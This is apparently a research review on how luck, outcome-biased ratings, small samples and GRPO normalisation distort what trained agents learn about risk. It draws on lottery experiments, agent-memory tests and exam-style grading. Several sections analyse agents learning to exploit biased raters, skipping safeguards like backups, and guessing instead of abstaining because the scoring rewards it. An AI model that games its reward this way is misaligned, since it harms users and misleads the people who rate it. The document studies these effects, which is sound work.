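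In a stochastic environment, keeping the successful runs selects for lucky events as well as good actions, and the agent can copy only the actions. This also makes small errors in imitation more serious. Russo proved that

loss of success rate ≤ √(M × imitation error / 2)

where M compares how often the successful runs visited each state with how often a perfect imitator would visit it, and takes the largest ratio. For text, M is 1. When luck matters, M can be larger, because the successful runs may be full of fortunate situations that the agent will seldom meet. An agent that learned from successful database changes might have seen few examples of a connection failing halfway through.

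A language model faces this problem once it acts as an agent. It chooses its command or message but not the reply, which is also part of the next state. A website may time out, a price may move before an order goes through, and a customer may accept an offer or walk away. Paster and colleagues expect other agents to be the largest source of chance in the real world. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that in games a high return may be due to a weak opponent. Similarly, an agent that imitates only successful negotiations could learn aggressive demands that worked because the other side happened to be lenient.

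A little chance may be tolerable. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived a limit on how far the average return can fall short of the return that the user asks for:

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest probability that a step departs from its usual result, α is the share of runs in the data that reached the requested return, and H is the number of steps, each worth at most 1. In a ten-step task where one step in 1,000 goes differently from usual, an agent asked for a return that a tenth of the runs reached can fall short by at most 1.2 out of 10. If only one run in 100 reached that return, the limit rises to 10.2, because a rarer success is more likely to have needed luck. That limit guarantees nothing, since the whole task is worth at most 10.

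In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) studied methods that repeat this kind of training with goals or returns as inputs. They proved that, under certain conditions, the results stay near-optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. For an environment further from deterministic, they found an example in which a tiny change in its probabilities made the agent's success at reaching its goals change abruptly. Testing such an agent under one set of odds may therefore poorly predict its performance when the odds shift slightly.

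## How do small numbers of rated runs change the result?

The averages so far assume enough runs for luck to cancel out. With few runs, an agent can learn the wrong choice in BACKUP or BOLD FIX even if every rating equals the true value of the result. Small samples often contain no rare disasters, which makes a bad gamble look safe. An early failure can also lead an agent to avoid a good gamble before it has enough evidence to judge it.

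### Disasters that don't show up

If an agent skips the backup ten times, the chance that the database survives every time is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If it skips the backup a hundred times, the chance is about 0.6%. With fewer than 100 runs, a single loss brings the average for skipping below the −1 for making the backup, so the agent learns the wrong choice only if none of those runs ends in a loss. A developer needs 59 runs that skipped the backup to bring the chance of seeing no losses below 5%, or 2,995 runs if the disaster happens once in 1,000.

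Estimates from small samples are correct on average, but a typical one is misleading. About 60% of ten-run samples give a value of 0 for skipping the backup, so a developer who trains on one such sample will usually conclude that skipping it is harmless. The other samples give an average of −12.5, far below the true value of −5.

People make a similar mistake when they learn odds from experience. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, compares learning from descriptions, such as reading about a medication's side effects, with learning from experience, such as testing software. People who read the odds tend to choose as if rare events were more likely than they are, while people who learn from experience tend to do the opposite, partly because a few tries often don't include the rare event.

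That can't be the only reason, because people also underweight rare events that they have seen several times. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had people choose 100 times between 0 for certain and a gamble that paid 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise lost 10. The gamble lost 0.1 on average. After each round, participants learned what both options had paid, so they saw the loss about ten times. They still chose the gamble 71% of the time. Agents running GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, chose it 74–90% of the time.

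A taste for risk doesn't explain these choices. When the rare event was a gain of 10 and the usual result a loss of 1, the gamble was the better option, but people chose it only 28% of the time and the models 14–49%. A rare event strongly affected the models' choices in the next round but had almost no effect a round later. The models were learning within a conversation, not through training, so the experiment is only weak evidence of what they would learn from training.

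The finding about people also applies to raters. A rater who has skipped many backups without trouble may judge an agent's decision to skip one too kindly. Asking the rater to ignore the outcome of the run would not correct this mistake.

### How many ratings are enough?

Luck contributes λ²σ² to the variance of a rating, so a higher outcome weight makes it harder to tell two actions apart. Suppose that raters also disagree for other reasons, which gives every rating an extra standard deviation of 2. A standard formula estimates how many ratings of each choice a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none:

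n ≈ 7.85 × (λ²σ² + 2 × 2²) / Δ²

In BACKUP, Δ is 4 and σ² is 475 for skipping and 0 for making the backup. The formula gives:

| Outcome weight λ | Ratings needed of each choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 1 | 237 |

These figures are approximate, especially the smaller ones, because the formula assumes that the average rating follows a bell curve. The figures also depend on raters judging decision quality correctly. If raters don't, a low outcome weight lets the agent learn the wrong answer quickly.

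When raters look only at results, rarer disasters require many more ratings. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000 units has the same expected loss as skipping the backup, but the developer would need about 12,000 ratings of each choice. With raters who correctly judge the decision, the developer would still need only four. If a simulator is available, the developer could get the extra runs by replaying the same task many times.

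Luck can cause much of the difference between real training runs. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a small language model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office where tools failed at random. The pattern of failures explained 33–38% of the variance in reward between runs of the same task at the start of training, and 44–53% after 100 steps. If luck causes half of the variance, a developer needs twice as many runs to compare behaviour as precisely as if all the runs had the same failures. Sakib chose a mix of failures that would make luck matter, so its share of the variance may be lower in other settings.

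### The hot stove effect

More runs help only if the agent keeps trying both options. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes how a learner that underrates an option avoids it and so never discovers the mistake. Overrating gets corrected because the learner keeps choosing the option. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. The effect is strongest for risky options because they produce more misleading bad results, so a person or an organisation can look risk-averse without disliking risk.

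Suppose an agent in BOLD FIX attempts the bold repair until it first fails, then always applies the patch. On average, the first failure comes on the fifth attempt. After ten tasks, only 11% of these agents would still attempt the bold repair. Over 100 tasks, they would average 6.1 per task, although they could have averaged 8 by always attempting the bold repair.

A more patient agent can make the same mistake. Suppose it starts with the correct value of the patch, 6, and abandons the bold repair only if its average return from that repair falls below 6. It gives up if the first attempt fails, which makes the average 0, or if the first succeeds and the second fails, which makes it 5. In total, 43% of these agents permanently abandon the better option, most of them within the first two attempts. The same rule works well in BACKUP, where never skipping the backup is the right policy, although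 the agent adopts it only after losing a database.

Most training lowers the probability of an action gradually instead of banning it. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that choose an option less often when it seems worse but don't avoid it altogether. An agent that developers retrain on users' responses, such as Cursor's Composer, could be vulnerable to this bias, because users can rate only what the current version does.

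Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved that a simple algorithm can become completely risk-averse in this way. The algorithm, ε-greedy, records the average reward from each action. It usually chooses the action with the highest average, but with a small probability ε it chooses at random. According to their theorem, the probability that it chooses the safe action approaches 1, even if risky actions have the same expected reward, under three conditions:

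- The probability ε falls towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite.
- An action with a certain result has the highest expected reward, possibly tied with others.
- The rewards of every other action follow a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its average.

The theorem also holds for gambles that pay 1 or −1 with equal probability. To see why, suppose the safe action always pays 0 and the risky one averages 0. While the total reward from the risky action is positive, the algorithm chooses it nearly every round, so the total changes quickly and can soon fall below zero. Once the total is negative, it changes only when the algorithm chooses the risky action at random. The total is therefore below zero more and more of the time, and the algorithm prefers the safe action whenever it is.

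The theorem concerns actions with equal expected rewards. If the risky action is better, as in BOLD FIX, the algorithm eventually learns to choose it, but it can stay risk-averse for a long time first. Haupt and Narayanan found this in a simulation where the risky action's reward averaged 0.1 and the safe action's was always 0. They also found risk aversion with asymmetric rewards. When the best action was slightly random, the algorithm favoured low variance but didn't become completely risk-averse.

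They describe two corrections. One adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions that the algorithm has seldom tried. The other divides each reward by the square root of the probability that the algorithm would choose that action, which gives more weight to results from unlikely choices. This correction needs enough random exploration, and it worked with two actions but failed in a simulation with three. Dividing by the probability itself would remove the bias from the estimates, but in simulations it made the algorithm risk-seeking.

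### Unequal learning from good and bad surprises

An algorithm can also become risk-averse by learning more from bad surprises than from good ones. A surprise is the difference between a result and the current estimate of an action's value. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002), the algorithm multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ before it updates the estimate, where κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the agent risk-averse, and a negative κ makes it risk-seeking.

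The ratio k = (1 + κ) / (1 − κ) shows how many times more the agent learns from a bad surprise than from a good one of the same size. The estimate settles where the upward and downward changes balance. If an action gives a good result G with probability p and otherwise a bad result B, then

settled estimate = [p × G + k(1 − p) × B] / [p + k(1 − p)]

| k | Value of skipping the backup (making it: −1) | Value of the bold repair (patch: 6) | What the agent learns |
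|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 9.8 | Skip the backup, attempt the bold repair |
| 1 | −5 | 8 | Make the backup, attempt the bold repair |
| 3 | −13.6 | 5.7 | Make the backup, apply the patch |

The agent makes the right choice in both examples if k is between about 0.19 and 2.7. The upper limit is the same as for raters who weigh shortfalls against the patch more heavily than gains. When k is 3, the agent behaves as if the bold repair failed 43% of the time instead of 20%. A later paper with the same title, *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, makes the general point that transforming surprises effectively transforms both the probabilities and the rewards.

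A developer could produce this imbalance unintentionally. Suppose users rate every failed repair but only a third of the successful ones, and the developer discards the unrated runs. The remaining bold repairs average 5.7, the same as when k is 3, and the agent learns to apply the patch. Collecting more runs would not help, because the same share of successes would go unrated.

### Small groups in language model training

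Developers often train language models on small groups of runs of the same task. With groups of eight, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation reversed what the agent learned in BACKUP. Larger groups weaken the effect. The table assumes, as before, that half the runs in each group skip the backup and that each run's luck is independent of the others'.

| Runs in the group | Average rescaled score for skipping |
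|---|---|
| 2 | +0.90 |
| 8 | +0.74 |
| 32 | +0.34 |
| 64 | +0.08 |
| Very many | −0.13 |

Training favours skipping until groups have more than about 80 runs. Sakib used groups of eight, and Bereket and Leskovec used groups of four in their gene experiment. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that when runs are independent, the rescaled update approaches the correct direction as groups grow, with an error roughly inversely proportional to group size.

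Dividing by the spread changes how the agent responds to rare, large results, but it doesn't create a general preference for variance. If a gamble's results are symmetric around the value of the safe option, its average rescaled score is zero for any group size. The worthwhile inspection that finds a fault in only 5% of runs is the mirror image of skipping the backup. With groups of eight it scores −0.74, so training discourages it. Small groups therefore favour options that usually win, much as comparisons between single runs do. In *GRPO might not be the best choice for multi-task RL training*, leloykun reports that GRPO slightly underperformed versions without the division, probably because dividing by the spread shrinks large rewards and penalties that carry useful information.

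The division is less of a problem when each run is scored only as a success or a failure. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then maximises an increasing function of the success rate, so the action that succeeds more often is still the better one. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division is useful in this setting because it adapts the size of each update to the task.

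Individual updates can still be very noisy. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lone success in a group of 16 gets a weight of 3.87, even if the model guessed the answer, while a success in an evenly split group gets 1. By the same formula, a lone failure in a group of 16 gets −3.87. Sakib describes a group of eight correct runs in which the grader wrongly fails one. That run scores −2.47 and each of the others +0.35.

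Large groups don't help if the same random outcome applies to every run. Bereket and Leskovec still found a bias towards overconfident predictions when they simulated groups of 1,000, because a single random outcome determined the rewards of the whole group. Suppose that in BACKUP, a fault destroys the database either in every run that skipped the backup or in none. Skipping then scores +1 in 95% of groups and −1 in the other 5%, an average of +0.90 for any group size. Using the same random outcome for all runs can make comparisons less noisy, but when disasters are rare, the developer would also have to drop the division.

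Choosing which groups to train on can push the agent towards caution instead. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language model agents in several environments, two of which involved chance. To make training more stable, they kept only the tasks whose runs had the most varied rewards, by default the top 25%. This delayed or prevented collapses in performance, but when luck causes the variation, such a filter selects unlucky groups. Suppose a developer applies it to BOLD FIX with groups of eight runs, four of which attempt the bold repair. In the groups that remain, the bold repair averages only 5.5, so the agent learns to prefer the patch. In BACKUP, the database would be lost in 20% of the remaining runs that skipped the backup, compared with 5% of all runs that skipped it.

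An agent can also become stuck with a bad habit. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that a group in which every run gets the same reward provides no learning signal. If all eight runs skip the backup and one loses the database, the rewards differ, but the update still doesn't discourage skipping. Scores within a group add up to zero, so the penalty for the run that lost the database cancels the credit to the other seven, which also skipped the backup. To learn to make backups, the agent needs a group in which at least one run made one. If it makes a backup in 1% of runs, 92% of groups of eight contain none.

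## Do people rewarded by outcome-biased judges choose worse gambles?

The most direct tests of the whole chain, from biased ratings to changed choices, used people as agents. In one set of experiments, the agents chose between lotteries with the same spread of results but different averages. In another, the lotteries had the same average but different spreads. Biased judges created bad incentives in both, but the agents only partly followed them.

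### Two lotteries and a bonus

Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, assigned 282 participants in Toulouse to be either agents or principals. Each agent chose one of two lotteries for a principal, a virtual wheel of fortune determined the outcome of both, and the principal kept the winnings from the chosen lottery. The principal then gave a €10 bonus either to her agent or to another agent picked at random, so withholding it from her agent didn't save her any money. Each pair interacted only once.

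The first pair of lotteries paid these amounts, in euro cents, with each position of the wheel equally likely:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | 1998 | 1076 | 154 | 1076 |
| Worse lottery | 109 | 1953 | 1031 | 1031 |

The worse lottery has the same three prizes as the better one, each reduced by 45 cents. Anyone who prefers more money should therefore choose the better lottery, whatever their attitude to risk. Economists call the better lottery dominant and the worse one dominated. The prizes are in a different order, so the dominated lottery pays more in two of the three positions.

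In a second arrangement, Loewenfeld reordered the worse lottery's prizes on the wheel (1031, 109, 1953) so that the better lottery paid more in two of the three positions. Each lottery's prizes and odds stayed the same.

The experiment also varied what principals knew when they decided on the bonus. In the "reward-after" treatment, they knew the agent's choice and what both lotteries had paid. In the "reward-before" treatment, they knew only the choice. Principals made a decision for every possible case, which showed how each would have responded to good and bad luck.

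### How a small bias reverses the incentive

In Loewenfeld's model, the principal wants to reward a good choice but gives too much weight to the position where the wheel happened to stop. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she awards the bonus when

λ × (chosen result − other result) + (1 − λ) × (chosen average − other average) > 0

The first term compares the two options after the outcome is known, and the second compares them before. As in the earlier formula for ratings, λ is an outcome weight, but here it applies to the difference between the two options.

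Suppose the agent chose the better lottery, which leads by 45 on average. In position 1 it also leads by 1,889 after the fact, so the agent gets the bonus for any λ. In positions 2 and 3 it trails by 877 after the fact, so the agent gets the bonus only if 45(1 − λ) is greater than 877λ, which means λ must be below 45/922, or about 0.05. With any higher λ, the better lottery earns the bonus one time in three and the worse lottery two times in three.

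The bonus has this effect because it is all or nothing. If principals paid in proportion to the weighted comparison, the differences after the fact would average (1,889 − 877 − 877) / 3 = 45, the same as the difference in averages. λ would then add only noise, as it does with straight-line scores.

The principal also has to compare the two lotteries on the same spin. If she gave a bonus whenever her winnings reached some threshold, she could never favour the worse lottery, because it is never more likely to reach one. If she compared separate spins, the better lottery would win two times in three. Raters of AI agents seldom see what another action would have produced with the same luck, although sometimes they can work it out. When nothing goes wrong in BACKUP, for example, they can tell that the agent didn't need a backup. Loewenfeld's formula then rewards skipping the backup if λ is above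 0.8, the same threshold as for comparisons of two runs.

Loewenfeld proved that such a trap can be constructed for any lottery with at least three different prizes, each with a probability below one half. There is always a dominated lottery that a sufficiently biased principal will reward more often. The probability that the dominated lottery pays more than the original can be as high as 1 minus the probability of the most likely prize. In the example, this limit is two-thirds.

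### What principals rewarded

Principals knew which lottery was better, since they took it 94% of the time when they chose for themselves at the end of the experiment. But in the first pair, principals who saw the results rewarded the choice of the better lottery 90% of the time in position 1 and only 24% of the time in position 3.

The table covers the arrangement in which the worse lottery usually pays more. The bonus gap, in percentage points, is the chance of a bonus for choosing the better lottery minus the chance for choosing the worse one.

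| Pair | Better lottery's lead | λ that reverses the incentive | Bonus gap, reward-before | Bonus gap, reward-after | Agents choosing the better lottery, before | Agents choosing the better lottery, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.45 | 0.05 | +27.9 | −5.5 | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| 2 | €1.10 | 0.12 | +42.6 | +11.0 | 81.6% | 68.5% |
| 3 | €3.59 | 0.61 | +63.2 | +21.5 | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| 4 | €5.23 | 0.89 | +63.2 | +30.6 | 89.0% | 91.8% |

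(Loewenfeld gives 0.5 as the threshold for pair 3, but by his formula the incentive reverses only at 0.61.)

Seeing the results weakened the incentive to choose well in every pair, but it reversed the average incentive only in pair 1. There, 22 of the 73 principals in reward-after were more likely to reward the worse lottery, although they chose the better one for themselves. Only 6 of the 68 in reward-before did this. (An older seminar abstract by Loewenfeld has principals rewarding the "dominant" lottery more often, which seems to be a misprint for "dominated".)

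Those 22 made up 71% of the principals who favoured either lottery, so more than half of all principals in reward-after rewarded the two equally often. A principal who gave the bonus whenever she won more than €10 would reward them equally often, because each lottery pays more than €10 in two positions out of three. Such a principal gives agents no incentive to choose either the better lottery or the worse one.

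Loewenfeld also estimated each principal's λ, leaving out 11 whose decisions didn't allow a reliable estimate. Of the other 62, 42% had a λ above 0.9 and 18% had one below 0.1. Fitting a single λ to the whole group gave 0.59, but a model in which every principal was either fully biased or unbiased fit better.

The mixture matters because 0.59 is well above the thresholds for pairs 1 and 2. If every principal had a λ of 0.59 and followed the formula exactly, the bonus gap would be −33 points in both pairs. Unbiased principals always reward the better lottery and never the worse one, a gap of +100, so even a few of them have a large influence on the average. In a pool of fully biased and unbiased principals, the average incentive therefore favours the worse lottery only if more than three-quarters are biased. In BACKUP, a smaller majority would be enough. If fully biased raters compared the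 two choices under the same luck, they would reward skipping 95% of the time and the backup 5%, so the average would favour skipping once about 53% of raters were biased.

### What agents believed and chose

Agents predicted the bias well. In reward-after, most expected the worse lottery in pairs 1 and 2 to give them a better chance of the bonus, but only in the arrangement where that lottery usually paid more. Their estimates of the bonus rates were off by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 23 in reward-before. If anything, they overestimated principals' bias, since their beliefs implied a λ of 0.79.

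Most still chose the better lottery. The share choosing it was significantly lower in reward-after than in reward-before in only one of eight comparisons (pair 2 in the table). Eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. For pairs 1 and 2, the arrangement of the prizes affected choices more in reward-after than in reward-before, which is some sign that people responded to the incentive. But Loewenfeld calls the evidence from this experiment weak at best.

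Concern for the principal doesn't easily explain why so many agents chose well. At the actual bonus rates in pair 1, choosing the better lottery reduced the agent's expected bonus by 55 cents and raised the principal's expected winnings by 45 cents. An agent who chose it for the principal's sake would have to value the principal's money more than his own. Loewenfeld can't entirely rule out a sense of duty, but he thinks many agents hadn't considered how principals would react. Agents in reward-after made their first choice in about 15 seconds, no longer than those in reward-before, who had less to think about. When Loewenfeld then asked for their beliefs about the bonus, they took 55 seconds per task to answer.

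He found further support in the choices agents made right after stating these beliefs. Among agents who expected the worse lottery to pay them better, those with higher scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to choose it. (The test's questions have intuitive answers that are wrong.) Agents with the top score took the better lottery in only 4 of 14 such choices (29%), while those with a score of zero took it in all 3 of theirs. These numbers are small, but the trend across all scores was statistically significant. Economics students also acted on their beliefs more often than others.

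Among principals, by contrast, high scorers were less biased. The worst combination may therefore be a sophisticated agent and an unsophisticated judge, a pairing Loewenfeld thinks is common in politics and finance.

### Repeated choices and second thoughts

*Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) describes a larger online version with a target of 880 participants. In its first three pairs of lotteries, a λ of 0.15 or less is enough to reverse the incentive. In one condition, each agent made a single round of choices, stated beliefs and then chose again, as in Toulouse. In the other, each agent kept the same principal and made 15 choices in each of four tasks, learning after each choice whether it had earned the bonus. These principals had a reason to reward good choices because they could influence what their agents did next.

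The perverse incentives appeared again in two online experiments with a broad sample of Americans, both when people met once and when principals could influence their agents through the bonus. The agents' choices also reflected these incentives, mainly among agents who scored high on cognitive reflection. These experiments provide better evidence than the Toulouse experiment that biased rewards lead people to choose worse options.

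The 2025 experiment also tested whether principals would correct themselves. They saw a summary of some of their bonus decisions and the incentives these created, and could then revise those decisions. The perverse incentives remained, which suggests that the bias wasn't just a careless mistake. The Toulouse results had suggested that it was, because principals who took longer over their decisions were less biased. Some principals may instead think it fair to reward results, as most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants did. So developers can't count on raters to fix the problem once they are shown what their ratings teach an agent.

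### When clients rated risk-taking

Loewenfeld's lotteries differ in quality but not in risk. In three experiments published in 2023, decision makers instead chose between a low-risk and a high-risk option with the same average outcome. Students first chose between two such options for themselves. The experimenters then made half of them clients and the rest decision makers. In each of 12 rounds, a decision maker chose for a new client, knowing which level of risk that client preferred, and the client rated the decision from 1 to 7. A good choice was one that matched the client's preference.

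Ratings had no effect on pay in the first experiment, but in the second they determined the decision makers' ranking and therefore their pay. Clients saw both the choice and its result. In half of the groups, participants also saw a ranked list of all the clients' results, which gave no information about whether a particular choice was good.

| Effect of ratings on pay | Ranking list | Rating gain from a matching choice | Rating gain from an above-average result | Matching choices |
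|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 1.15 | 1.72 | 75.7% |
| None | Yes | 1.09 | 1.71 | 66.0% |
| Determine pay | No | 0.38 | 1.78 | 76.1% |
| Determine pay | Yes | 0.14 | 2.64 | 56.5% |

Biased feedback can be better than none. When nobody rated the decision makers, 66.7% of their choices matched the client's preference. Ratings without a ranking list raised this share to 75.7%, even though the ratings depended heavily on luck.

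The last two rows are the main evidence that outcome bias changed behaviour. The ranking list made ratings depend more on results, and the share of choices matching the client's preference fell by almost 20 percentage points. Most of the fall occurred when the decision maker's own preference differed from the client's. In those cases, the share was 70.2% without the list and 38.6% with it. Decision makers were also more likely to follow the client's preference when their ratings had reflected the choice and not just the result. In a statistical analysis, this difference in feedback accounted for part of the list's effect.

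Other comparisons in the table fit this explanation less well. When ratings began to determine pay, the reward for a matching choice fell by two-thirds, yet decision makers matched their clients' preferences just as often (first and third rows). The list also reduced matching choices even when it had no effect on ratings (first two rows). Decision makers saw the list too, and in the first experiment it led them to take more risk, perhaps because it made them more competitive. In the second experiment, the pay scheme may also have encouraged risk. The top four of 12 decision makers shared most of the money and the bottom four got nothing, which could reward variance much as a convex rating function does.

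In the third experiment, clients saw only the results. Very high and very low results pointed to the high-risk option, so a client who preferred high risk should have treated even a very low result as evidence of a matching choice. Instead, clients of both types gave higher ratings to higher results. The list made this bias stronger again but didn't significantly change the share of matching choices (62.5% without it and 66.9% with it). Decision makers could hardly tell from a rating whether the client was judging the choice or the luck. More outcome bias therefore doesn't always produce worse choices, at least over 12 rounds with changing clients.

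### Would a trained agent follow the same incentives?

In Toulouse, many agents seem to have chosen well because they didn't work out what principals would reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns directly from rewards, so even an agent with no model of its raters can end up exploiting their bias. If the bonuses for pair 1 were the only reward, a standard algorithm that kept trying both lotteries for long enough would learn to choose the worse one.

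A policy might need many ratings to learn from outcome-biased feedback. By the earlier formula for the number of ratings, reliably detecting a gap of 5.5 percentage points takes more than 1,000 ratings of each lottery. Detecting the 33-point gap created by a single fully biased principal takes about 31. The human agents who made 15 choices with the same principal therefore had little chance to learn from feedback alone, whereas developers can give a policy thousands of rated runs or let a reward model score new ones.

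People also seem to respond more to such patterns with experience. Loewenfeld mentions pilot data in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries for themselves and saw the results each time. They knew from the start how the prizes lined up, but this had very little effect on their choices at first. After a while, it affected most participants. He finds it hard to imagine that an expert who serves many one-time customers would not learn to exploit their bias. An AI agent that learns from the ratings of many users is in a similar position.

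The agent's starting behaviour may offer some protection. Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. If β is the strength of the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the worse choice by e^(reward gap / β). If a model starts out choosing the better lottery 70.5% of the time, as the Toulouse agents did, and the reward gap is 0.055 in favour of the worse one, the trained model would choose the better lottery 58% of the time with β = 0.1 and 1% of the time with β = 0.01.

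A moderate penalty can thus preserve good behaviour against a weak bias, but it does little against a strong one. In BACKUP, if all raters were fully biased, skipping the backup would earn 0.9 more reward than making it. Even with β = 0.1, a model that initially made the backup 70.5% of the time would end up making it in about 3 of 10,000 runs.

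## Has the effect been seen in trained language models and agents?

No known experiment has tested the whole chain from outcome-biased ratings to risk-taking in an AI system. A direct test would need raters who know the outcome of each run, an environment in which chance affects that outcome, and a measure of the agent's risk-taking before and after training on the ratings. Several studies have one or two of these parts.

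Tung and colleagues simulated each of a robot's actions 50 times among moving pedestrians, so chance affected the results. But they also simulated the raters, and measured how well the learned rewards served those raters, not whether outcome bias made the robot bolder or more timid. In the user study of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), real people rated segments of behaviour, and the researchers trained five reward models on each participant's ratings. Participants often rated segments with similar returns differently, but we can't tell from this whether they were responding to luck. In Liang and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the simulated customer knew the result, but luck hardly affected that result.

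### Lessons from an unlucky run

The closest test concerns an agent's memory, not its training. Some agents write themselves a lesson after each run and read it before the next one. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether such lessons cause good or bad luck in one run to influence the next decision. He created 256 recurring tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two interchangeable tools. A log showed that the better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50–70%. An agent used one of the tools in a run where a script determined whether it worked. A language model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the last result and the lesson, and named the tool it would use next.

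The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool, averaged over 11 models.

| Previous run | With an irrelevant note | With the lesson from that run |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool, succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool, failed | 0.4% | 11.6% |
| Worse tool, succeeded | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool, failed | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Bad luck after a good decision had a clear effect, but good luck after a bad decision had almost none. After an unlucky failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

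Some of these switches may have been reasonable, because a model could suspect that the tool had just broken when the log didn't rule this out. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so switching was a mistake. The lesson raised the switching rate by about 4 percentage points in those tasks, compared with 18 points in the others.

The switches are also poor evidence of risk-seeking. Choosing the worse tool fits the definition, since its success rate is lower and its results vary more. But the switches look more like the hot stove effect, because in the three examples Nakayashiki prints, the lesson was to change tools after an error, and the model applied that advice to its first choice in the next run.

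The instructions for writing lessons may explain why only failures mattered. Nakayashiki used the released instructions from a system called ReasoningBank, which has one set for successes and another for failures. Under the failure set, the model has to write recovery procedures, which encourages it to recommend a change. When he used a single set for both results and let the model say that nothing needed to change, the worse tool's share after an unlucky failure fell to 3.1%. He made both changes at once, so it's unclear which one helped. None of these experiments changed the models' weights, and training on many ratings might average out luck that a single lesson preserves.

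### Scoring that rewards guessing

Exam-style grading is a simpler case where scoring by results rewards gambling. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so even a 1% chance beats admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that the best strategy under such grading is never to abstain, and lists GPQA, SWE-bench and other widely used tests that grade this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests should instead state a confidence target in their instructions, specifying how sure the model must be before it answers.

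The break-even point is easy to calculate. If a wrong answer loses m points and abstaining earns a points, answering has the higher average score when

p − (1 − p)m > a, or p > (a + m) / (1 + m)

| Score for a wrong answer | Score for "I don't know" | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% |
| −3 | 0 | 75% |
| −9 | 0 | 90% |

Suppose a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good. A model with a 30% chance of being right should abstain, because answering is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average. But under right-or-wrong grading, answering scores 0.3 on average, so the model learns to guess. Guessing maximises its score but gives the user a worse average outcome and a wider spread of outcomes. As with a floor in BACKUP, the cause is that the rating function scores a harmful result no lower than a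 harmless one.

This can happen without outcome bias in the grader, whose job is to mark the answer and who does so correctly. The uncertainty is also of a different kind. A country's capital doesn't change from run to run, so chance enters only because the model doesn't know the answer. Still, the grader gives a lucky guess the same credit as knowledge, just as someone with an outcome weight of 1 gives a lucky gamble the same credit as a sound decision.

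Changing the scores changes how trained models behave. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that gives models some reward for saying "I don't know". Across several models and datasets, moderate rewards for this response could substantially reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the mathematical claim that the shape of the rating function affects how willing an agent is to take a chance, but it doesn't show that human raters apply a function of that shape.

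A wrong answer is weak evidence of risk-taking, however. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, an incorrect response need not come from random guessing, and a confident one need not be correct. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer under right-or-wrong grading. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model estimated its chance at 30%, correctly, and guessed because a wrong answer would lose nothing. This is risk-taking. Announcing a penalty of 3 points should make the model abstain.
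- It estimated its chance at 90% when such answers are right only 30% of the time. This is overconfidence. The same penalty would not stop it, because 90% is above the break-even point of 75%.
- It estimated its chance at 90%, such answers are right 90% of the time, and this was one of the exceptions. The decision to answer was sound even though the answer was an error.

A researcher who wants to distinguish the three has to measure the model's confidence, its accuracy over many similar questions and its response to different penalties. A developer who counts only wrong answers will not be able to tell them apart.

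Developers can also reward the stated confidence directly. In one standard scheme, the model states a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 − (1 − c)² if its answer is right and 1 − c² if the answer is wrong. The average reward is highest when c equals the true probability of being right. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.79 if it states 0.3, but only 0.30 if it states 1. Bereket and Leskovec's logarithmic reward is also highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

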